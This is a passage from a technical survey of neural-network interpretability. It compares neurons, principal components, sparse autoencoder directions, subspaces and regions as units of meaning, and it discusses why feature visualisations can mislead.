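A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if this overlap exceeded 0.04. Randomly rotating the layer's axes left far fewer concepts with a detector, although the rotated activations contained the same information.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The top few images for a random direction may share a theme because one or two neurons with large weights fire strongly on all of them. Bau and his co-authors used a harder test, in which a direction had to pick out the right part of the image across the whole dataset. Their threshold was lenient, though, so a neuron could pass as a lamp detector while also responding to other things. Their result is also weak evidence about PCA, which derives its axes from the data rather than at random.

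### The cat-and-car neuron

Two examples from InceptionV1, both in *Zoom In*, did much to turn researchers away from individual neurons. One was a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other was a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in which a car signal seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Anthropic (2023) used the cat-and-car neuron in a paper on dictionary learning to illustrate why neurons are not a natural unit for people to interpret.

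In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that both examples were errors. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and attributes the apparent disorder in InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools for inspecting it.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, by the journalist 高 (2026), describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the cat-and-car neuron. They adjusted the image synthesis to match more closely how real photographs activate the neuron, and looked at what suppressed it as well as what excited it. V-shaped outlines excited it, including a fox's pointed face, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat, while round shapes such as balls and wheels suppressed it. Earlier synthetic images were misleading because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that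 the optimisation tends to add whiskers and fur.

The flames and the fireboat are good evidence for the new reading, because nobody who thought this neuron represented cats and cars would have predicted them. A stricter test would be to draw plain Vs on a blank background at many angles, much as Gorton did with curves. The round shapes tell us less about what the network uses, because after the ReLU, later layers cannot distinguish a wheel that suppresses the neuron strongly from an image that suppresses it slightly.

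### The car among the dogs

According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as dogs' faces and the fronts of cars. Optimised images showed only dogs because dogs far outnumber cars in the training photographs. Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace and ablate the circuit, and found that the signal for "facing forward" later divides between circuits for cars and dogs.

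If the network had stored the car signal among unrelated dog neurons to save space, some later neuron should recover it from the right combination of them. Cammarata reports that no later neuron does this, and he knows of no other published circuit with the shape that superposition would require. This removes a well-known example of superposition in a real image network, but one misread circuit cannot show that superposition is absent elsewhere.

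Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. In the improved network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He then varied the size over a 300-fold range and found the networks broadly interpretable throughout. A small network might have a single neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for specific kinds.

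These figures are for the improved networks. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. AlexNet is even older, so its architecture may be one reason Dey and colleagues found principal components easier to interpret than its neurons.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things, and then it can extend to things related to those. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 高's image example, a neuron that detects rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination arbitrary.

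Under superposition, many groupings of features would work almost equally well, so you can infer almost nothing about the rest of a group from one of its features. Each feature is connected to the one it developed from, however, if the group formed by recursive generalization.

Such connections are easy to invent afterwards, because a long enough chain of associations can link almost any two things. A better test is the order in which the neuron's responses develop during training. If the connection is real, saved copies of the network should respond to "diy" before "do it yourself", and neurons chosen at random should show similar intermediate stages. Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and says that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. Even if he is right, the neuron is still mixed, because you cannot tell from its activation which of the two phrases the text contained.

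Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. This layer has no residual stream, so signals could not bypass the bottleneck. He reports that all ten neurons were interpretable but responded to a wider range of features than before. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten earlier neurons for curves at different angles, and two others responded to round shapes.

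Unlike the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, an image classifier can discard a curve's angle if it can still recognise the object without it. Curves may also be too common in photographs for the toy model to predict much superposition in this layer. Narrowing a late layer, where features are rarer, would be a harder test.

高 adds that SAE directions responded to a range of inputs several times wider than the original neurons did. That would be odd for a method intended to separate features. In Gorton's examples, by contrast, an SAE split a neuron that responded to two curve orientations mainly into narrower directions.

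### Ninety per cent of what?

Studies from 2023 found few readable neurons in language models. Cammarata recalls that raters gave the median neuron of a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 points, and that a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. The models, tools and standards all differ, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure how much more readable neurons in language models have become.

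The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if we count only its strong activations, but several related jobs if we include the weak ones. Responding to closely related idioms in two languages could likewise count as one job or two. Some apparent second jobs were errors by the tool. For example, it missed that the *Titanic* neuron often fired where "boat" was the next word, because it used only the preceding text.

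Cammarata acknowledges all this and treats the percentage as a rough guide. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. A lenient count may be enough for someone who wants to know why a neuron groups certain things together, but it is not enough for someone who wants to use the neuron to detect only mentions of the *Titanic*.

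### How much the weak activations matter

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how much weak activations matter by removing them from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 per cent.

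They also traced what drives each neuron and how later neurons use its output, and sorted its important firings into modes, each with its own computational role. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron can respond to quite different texts and still have a single role by this definition. Some neurons were polysemantic even under this definition.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested what other models could do with them. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron's subject, such as Colorado. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and substituted activations that a model had guessed for each token from the description. For strong activations,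 this undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could undo. The descriptions also made it possible to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

An agent that invents themes, as GPT-3 sometimes did for singular directions, would make neurons look meaningful whether or not they are. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random directions as baselines, a comparison Szegedy and his co-authors had made by eye. But random directions are a weak baseline, and comparing neurons with the principal components of the same activations would be more relevant to choosing a basis.

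*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a published reply, points out that the sparsity figures come from a single model. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In the four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
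|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, reading everything behind one prediction of the largest model would still mean going through 286,000 activations.

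inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2 per cent figure. Tigges and colleagues had left one group of neurons untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. With that group included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share down to 12 per cent.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because it sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with K-means made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The group also plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent.

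In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts that some of the work should carry over to other models, but regrets that outsiders cannot check this on models whose architectures laboratories have not published.

### What a neuron adds

A neuron's inputs can seem unrelated even when its effect on the output is coherent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron in layer 28 is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel's author is John. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", but its automatically generated description, which is based on what activates it, does not mention the name.

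Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what neurons add to the residual stream. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to estimate which concepts a vector inside the model represents. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

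This figure can be much lower than older estimates of polysemanticity because a neuron like the John neuron, which responds to two unrelated subjects but adds only one concept, is not counted as polysemantic. The figure also depends on how well the lens works. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values to the J-lens's average, and they developed an improved version. A noisy reading could hide a weak second concept or suggest one that is not there.

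Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons still generally represented concepts related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) selected neurons using their descriptions, the texts that activate them and what they add to the model's activations. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can combine many neurons, so this suggests that useful information about harmfulness is spread across several of them. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

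### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for a particular behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and paired each with a version such as "The parent", which should continue with "is". For each type of sentence, they used 300 pairs to find the most influential units and another 40 to test them. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they kept its activations and replaced all the others with averages over a dataset. Its faithfulness is

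[m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average value. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else. If the circuit contains all that matters, the preference for the correct verb should then disappear.

Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's influence by multiplying the change in its activation between the paired sentences by the effect on m of a small change in that activation. With an improved version of this method, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results. The SAE circuits were no sparser. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons used the coordinates of a layer's output, where the layer's weights have already mixed the neurons together. Circuits in those coordinates needed about 100 times as many units as circuits of neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest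 that this is because the nonlinearity acts on the neurons and not on the output coordinates.

A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons for this question and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Steering five of the six changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of a set of 50 such questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

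The experiment shows that single neurons can have a large and predictable effect. It is weaker evidence that neurons in general are readable, because the researchers hand-picked the 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How far this conflicts with the other views

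A few dozen principal components explain as much variance in an AlexNet layer as thousands of neurons do, but this is compatible with sparse neurons. The comparison uses one fixed set of directions for all images, whereas Tigges and colleagues kept different neurons for different inputs. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, each active independently and at the same strength for 1 per cent of inputs. A typical input activates about ten neurons. But all 1,000 have the same variance, so explaining 80 per cent of the total takes 800 neurons or 800 principal components.

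Other findings conflict more directly. Klindt and colleagues split the neurons of their ResNet50 layer into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, and K-means directions improved on both. Participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments also recognised the patterns of NMF directions more easily than those of neurons. Both studies used older convolutional networks and relied on the most strongly activating images. Repeating them on Cammarata's improved networks would help show whether architecture explains the disagreement.

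Evidence against superposition would also not be enough to show that neurons are the right unit. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features can be perpendicular to each other and still lie at an angle to the neuron axes.

### Where there are no neurons

The argument from nonlinearity does not apply to the residual stream, because one could rotate the stream and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model does. The very large coordinates in many models suggest that training affects the stream's axes differently, but they are no reason to expect each coordinate to represent a feature.

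In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, while each layer has 14,336 neurons. Together, the neurons of a layer add

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

to the stream. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, except that the directions come from the network's own weights. It is therefore consistent to hold that neurons are readable and that the residual stream represents more features than it has dimensions.

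Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, holds roughly this position. She expects compression in the residual stream, where it is needed more, but not among the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also cites a method for breaking a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components than neurons. If she is right, someone who runs PCA on the residual stream should compare the principal components with sparse directions or with the neurons' output vectors, since there is no particular reason to expect the stream's own coordinates to be meaningful.

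## The case for regions and subspaces over single directions

Researchers interpret principal components, sparse directions and neurons one score at a time. Some think that no set of single directions, however well chosen, can describe a layer properly. Some features may occupy several dimensions, and researchers would then need to interpret a subspace, such as a plane. A direction may also have a clear meaning in one part of activation space and a different meaning elsewhere, and they would then need to interpret a region.

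### A circle needs two axes

Suppose a layer represents the orientation θ of a curve by two coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ). As the curve rotates, the activation vector moves around a circle.

| Orientation | Score on axis 1 | Score on axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 240° | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| 300° | 0.50 | −0.87 |

Curves at 60 and 300 degrees have the same score on axis 1, and curves at 60 and 120 degrees have the same score on axis 2. Someone who inspected either axis alone would find different curves with the same score and might call the axis polysemantic. The two scores together identify the orientation. Rotating the axes only changes which orientations share a score. If all orientations are equally common, PCA's choice of axes is also arbitrary, as with the circle of months.

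### When two dimensions make one feature

A plane can also contain two separate features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that separates the two cases. A feature is reducible under this definition if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude might be independent, and directions for different breeds of dog might never be active together. The circle is irreducible because its two scores depend on each other however the axes are rotated. For example, if cos θ is 0.5, then sin θ must be 0.87 or −0.87.

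Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they come. They sorted the SAE directions of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from each cluster alone, and scored the results after PCA. The clusters with circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The circles usually appeared on the second and third components. The first component reflected how strongly the cluster was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone, and the circle would not be visible in a plot of the first component alone.

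They then tested whether models use such circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They fitted a plane within the first five principal components of the activations for these prompts, chosen so that the days lay on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector.

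When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the model's answer followed the point's angle. This is good evidence that the plane works as a unit in this task. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so a circle in a plot does not show that a model can calculate with it. The researchers found few other interpretable examples, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

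### Sparse directions along a curve

An SAE can still represent a circle, but it has to use several directions. If each direction becomes active only when its dot product with the activation vector exceeds 0.9, it covers about 52 degrees, so seven are needed to cover the full circle. Each would look like a separate feature for one range of orientations.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold, their word for a curved structure with few dimensions:

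- Capture: a small, fixed group of directions spans the whole structure, and the same group is active at every point on it.
- Shattering: each direction covers its own stretch, and few of them are active together.
- Dilution: many directions cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* summarises a study of how SAEs represent days, colours, temperatures and other graded concepts. The study used SAEs of five designs, trained on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. PCA on the activations for each concept showed a smooth curve or surface that a few components described well. The SAEs needed far more directions than the curve or surface had dimensions, which is called dilution. In the summary's temperature example, one direction, labelled as cold weather, is active at one end of the curve, and another, labelled as extreme heat,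 at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the two directions belong to one scale.

This is another possible explanation for why retrained SAEs learn different dictionaries. A circle can be cut into seven arcs starting from any point, so two SAEs can have no directions in common and still reconstruct the circle equally well.

A researcher could try to regroup the directions afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues found that cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not separate the directions for colours, days and temperature. Statistics on which directions are active together worked better, and also revealed a scale of scientific uncertainty that nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still consider regrouping unreliable, because many directions respond to parts of more than one structure.

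### Blocks of directions

The alternative is to fit the subspaces from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with block-sparse featurizers, which reconstruct an activation vector as

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Each D is now a block of b directions, and each z is a vector of b coordinates within that block. The simplest version computes all the coordinates, keeps the k blocks whose z vectors have the largest norms, and sets the others to zero. The coordinates don't pass through a ReLU, so they can be negative and a block can contain a full circle. With b = 1, the method reduces to an SAE with signed strengths.

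The length of z measures how strongly a feature is present, and z's coordinates give the position within the feature. Rotating the axes inside a block changes neither the length nor the reconstruction, so the fitted axes are arbitrary. To get readable axes, the researchers run PCA on each block's contribution. This applies PCA to one small subspace at a time, after the sparse fit has separated it from the rest of the layer.

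Bigger blocks always reconstruct better, so the comparison with SAEs used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy. Some of those bits record which blocks or directions are active. Choosing 8 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 64 bits, while choosing 32 single directions out of 4,000 takes about 265. Blocks save these bits because the directions in a block can only be selected together, but a poor grouping would cancel the saving by increasing the error. On DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, blocks had a shorter description length than single directions at every dictionary size, and the best blocks had two to four dimensions.

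In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun found that blocks given up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average. They measured this by stable rank, which is a block's total squared activation divided by the part along its strongest direction. It is 1 for a line and 2 for an evenly covered circle. They suggest that the average of about three reflects the three-dimensional scenes in photographs. But a block could also reach a rank of two or three by combining separate features that tend to occur together.

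Some individual blocks passed more specific tests. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun, and looked for blocks that varied with the light. One block's strength followed the amount of sunlight on the object, and another's followed the cast shadow, whatever the object was. In SDXL, a text-to-image model, moving the activation within one block produced pretzels with different twists.

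### Curve detectors again

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 allow a direct comparison with neurons and SAE directions, each of which covers a narrow range of orientations. A single block stayed active for all orientations. As an artificial curve turned through an angle θ, the block's contribution could be written as a sum of waves:

m(θ) = p₁ cos θ + q₁ sin θ + p₂ cos 2θ + q₂ sin 2θ + …

The p's and q's are fixed vectors. The waves with one, two and three cycles per turn accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The two-cycle wave has the same value for opposite orientations, which Fel and colleagues use to explain why some neurons in the network respond to both. Such a neuron looks polysemantic on its own, but it fits the overall pattern of waves.

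They conclude that the many separate SAE directions for curves are an artefact of the method, but the neurons are part of the network. If each neuron in a ring responds to its own narrow range of orientations, the covariance between two neurons depends only on how far apart their preferred orientations are, as with the months of the year. PCA would then return sines and cosines, usually with less variance at higher frequencies. So the block and the ring of detectors can both correctly describe the same activations, and the experiment does not show which one later layers use.

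### Regions with their own linear map

So far, a feature has kept its meaning wherever it occurs. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, question this because ReLUs switch on and off. Suppose that an activation has strength t along some direction, and that two neurons in the next layer compute

A = ReLU(t) and B = ReLU(t − 2)

Later, the network calculates a cat score of A − 3B and a car score of B. At t = 1, the cat score is 1 and the car score is 0. At t = 3, the cat score is 0 and the car score is 1. The direction is polysemantic, but it has one meaning when t is below 2 and shifts towards another as t rises above 2.

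Each ReLU neuron generally divides activation space in two, and together the neurons divide it into many flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one region, every neuron stays on or stays off, so the rest of the network computes a fixed linear map plus a constant. A list recording each neuron as 1 (on) or 0 (off) identifies the region. Neighbouring regions differ in one entry of this list and usually have similar maps. There are too many regions to study one by one, so Black and colleagues treat a group of nearby regions as the unit of meaning. A polysemantic direction would then pass through several groups, each with a single meaning.

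They tested three predictions. The first was that regions would be monosemantic where directions are not. They clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 and judged that most clusters had one theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the on-off lists also gave readable groups. But they point out that any small enough region should contain similar inputs, so these results are weak evidence for polytopes in particular. When they ran NMF on a layer of GPT-2, the directions it found also looked largely monosemantic, which suggests that many directions keep their meaning across regions.

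They also expected the network to place more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure this in InceptionV1, they counted the neurons that differed between two images and divided by the distance between their activation vectors. This boundary density was higher between classes in the trained network but not in an untrained one. The difference was small but grew in later layers.

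The remaining prediction was that lengthening or shortening an activation vector would change the predicted class where the vector crossed many boundaries. This held only in part. Boundaries were dense between the original vector and the origin, but the class also changed far from the origin, where boundaries were few. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the account was worth its complexity. The account is also less exact for language models such as GPT-2, whose neurons switch on gradually and whose attention heads multiply activations together.

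### A local form of PCA

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, find regions from the activations alone, using a mixture of factor analysers. The model describes activation space as K overlapping Gaussian clouds. Cloud k has a centre μₖ and a matrix Wₖ with a few columns, its local axes. An activation vector that belongs to the cloud has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

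where z holds the local coordinates and ε is noise, with a separate variance for each coordinate of the layer. To describe a new activation vector, the method proceeds as follows.

1. It computes how likely the vector is under each cloud, weights this by how common the cloud is, and divides by the total over all clouds. This gives the probability that each cloud produced the vector.
2. It takes the likeliest cloud and subtracts the centre μₖ.
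3. It estimates the local coordinates z from the remaining offset.

For the circle of orientations, one cloud might be centred on 60 degrees, at (0.50, 0.87), with a local axis (−0.87, 0.50) along the circle. A curve at 70 degrees would have a local coordinate of about 0.17. Adding 0.17 times the axis to the centre gives (0.35, 0.95), close to the true position of (0.34, 0.94).

Fitting a mixture of factor analyzers is nearly the same as running PCA separately in each region, subtracting the local mean and then finding a few directions of local variation. If the noise had the same variance in every coordinate, the model would be a mixture of probabilistic PCAs. Instead, each coordinate has its own noise variance, so a coordinate that varies a lot but independently of the others need not take up an axis. Rotating the local axes doesn't change the fit, so only the subspace they span has a definite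 meaning.

Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 clouds, each with ten axes, to activations from layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One cloud covered film and book genres, and its axes separated fantasy from sitcoms and spy stories. Another contained only the word "National", and its axes separated sports leagues from committees and historic registers.

They also used a benchmark that tests whether changing the parts of an activation that a method selects changes one specific thing the model computes, such as which continent a city is in. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DAS is a supervised method that learns its directions from the labelled task.

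| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
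| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat global PCA on seven of the eight tasks. The smallest mixture offers 11,000 centres and axes, while PCA on Llama has at most 4,096 components, but the number of candidates alone probably doesn't explain the result, since SAEs also offer many directions and did worse. When Shafran and colleagues tested Gemma using only the centres, accuracy on the three geographical tasks hardly changed, while accuracy on multiple choice fell from 80 to 39 per cent. The geographical tasks therefore depended on which region an activation was in, and the axes, which are the part of the method that resembles PCA, added almost nothing.

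Moving activations towards a centre also steered the models better than SAE directions did in most of the layers tested, but telling the models what to discuss worked better still.

### Regions that add up

A mixture assumes that each activation vector comes from one region. If ten animals can each appear against ten backgrounds, it may need 100 regions, whereas a method that adds an animal part to a background part needs 20 parts. Fel and colleagues tested this with artificial vectors, each the sum of points from several known shapes. Block-sparse featurizers recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for a standard SAE and 38 per cent for the mixture. Adding the contributions of several regions raised the mixture's result to 88 per cent. The data matched the assumptions of block-sparse featurizers, so the test shows how a mixture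 can fail but not how often it does in real layers.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that activations in DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, are sums of points from several bounded regions. They began with an SAE of 32,000 directions and found patterns that did not fit the idea that features are sparse and nearly perpendicular. Some pairs of directions were almost opposite and had opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts. An SAE needs two directions to represent such a contrast, while a principal component can represent it with its two ends. Three other directions were active across the whole dataset and encoded a patch's position in the image.

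The researchers also ran PCA on the patches of single images and coloured each patch by its first three scores. The colours changed smoothly and followed the outlines of objects. The maps stayed smooth after the researchers removed position information, so position alone does not explain the smoothness. It was a plausible explanation because the model's information about position shrinks to a plane by the last layers, but position mostly matched components three to five.

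Their explanation is based on attention, where each head outputs a weighted average of vectors. The output therefore lies in the region between those vectors, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. A patch might combine a point among the animals with a point among the colours. As evidence, they found that mixtures of only ten reference points per image reconstructed its patches as well as the SAE did. The comparison gives the reference points an advantage, because the method fits them to each image separately but uses a single SAE for all images.

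Even if the proposal is right, the activations do not determine the regions. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

### Features that do not add up

Blocks, sparse directions and principal components all describe an activation vector as a sum of parts, but a model's features may not have to work this way. In one thought experiment, a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" has its own direction, which is also a particular combination of these attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read size, perhaps for houses as well as animals.

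The activation vector a can then be written in two ways:

a = Σ (animal strength × animal direction)

a = Σ (attribute value × attribute direction)

Each sum equals a, so adding them gives 2a. A dictionary could include all 1,050 directions and halve their strengths, but the strengths would no longer be the values that the circuits read. If a researcher uses only the animal directions, a circuit that reads size appears to have 1,000 small connections. A simple fact about elephants appears to depend on fifty directions if the dictionary contains only attributes.

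Critics reply that the attributes are then the real units, since the model cannot represent an elephant separately from its attributes. A counterargument is that some combinations are still special because particular circuits detect them. No experiment has established how common this arrangement is, but it would affect blocks as much as principal components. A block might match the right 50-dimensional subspace, and PCA inside it could still return neither the animals nor the attributes. A possible remedy is to first break the network's weights into simple circuits, then see which directions those circuits read.

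### More choices and harder labels

PCA requires few decisions from the analyst. With a mixture model, the analyst chooses the number of regions and the number of local axes. With a block method, the analyst chooses the number of blocks, their size and how many may be active. These settings affect what counts as a feature. Shafran and colleagues found that when they used more regions, each became narrower and one concept often extended over several. In a sample of 670 regions, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Someone who wants a region for emotions may have to combine separate regions for happiness and surprise.

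Labels also become harder to write and check. A direction can have a short name at each end, but a block needs something closer to a map. Shafran and colleagues rated 96 per cent of the mixture's description of an activation as interpretable, compared with 29 per cent for SAEs, but the two percentages measure different things. For a local offset, annotators only had to see a theme shared by the nearest examples and weaker or absent among distant ones. For an SAE direction, an existing written description had to fit the text.

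The hardest question is when a subspace contains one feature. Any two directions span a plane, and the whole layer is also a subspace, so a method that allows larger units can always treat a mixture of features as one. Engels and colleagues' definition helps, but it depends only on how activations are distributed across inputs. An object's width and height are both always present and usually correlated. Unless their distribution has a special form, no rotation makes them independent, so the definition would count them as one feature, although most people would name two. If the distribution is Gaussian, rotating to the principal components does make the parts independent, but each component may combine width with height.

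## What a visualisation can and cannot show about a direction

Researchers usually name a unit by looking at pictures or, for a language model, passages of text. Maximally activating images and optimised images both come from the extreme end of a direction. A direction that mixes two features can appear to represent only one there, even if the method that produced the pictures worked as intended.

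### How the extremes hide a second feature

Suppose a direction has weights of roughly 0.9 on texture and 0.4 on edges. In the researcher's photographs, texture reaches a strength of 10 and edges reach 20, but strong textures and strong edges never appear in the same patch. The most textured patch scores 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the patch with the strongest edge scores 0.4 × 20 = 8. If at least nine patches have a texture strength above 8.9, the nine highest-scoring patches will all show texture, even though edges affect the scores almost as much. At a score of 7, the researcher would find both patches with a texture strength of about 7.8 and patches with an edge strength of 17.5.

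If strong textures and strong edges occur together, patches with both can score 17 and fill the top of the list. The researcher may then name the direction "furry outlines", although it only adds up two separate amounts. Scoring patches that contain only one of the features would show whether the direction adds them or detects their combination. These patches score 9 and 8 if the direction adds the features, and near zero if it detects the combination.

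Suppose an image's score along a direction is 9t + 8e, where t and e are the strengths of texture and edges as fractions of their maximum. An image optimised for this score can blend the two features or show only one, depending on how much they compete for the same pixels.

| Competition between the features | Best image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None: t and e can both reach 1 | Both at full strength | 17 |
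| Mild: t² + e² = 1 | Texture at 75%, edges at 66% | 12 |
| Strong: t + e = 1 | Texture alone | 9 |

If the features compete even more strongly, so that any mixture scores worse than either feature alone, gradient ascent can also get stuck on edges. The random noise at the start then determines which feature appears in the picture.

The penalty on unnatural images also affects the picture. *Feature Visualization* points out that penalising differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses real edges along with the noise. A picture of our mixed direction might therefore lack edges even if the direction responds to them. Some researchers instead use a generative model of natural images, which produces realistic pictures but makes it unclear which parts come from the network under study.

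### Two ways to fake a visualisation

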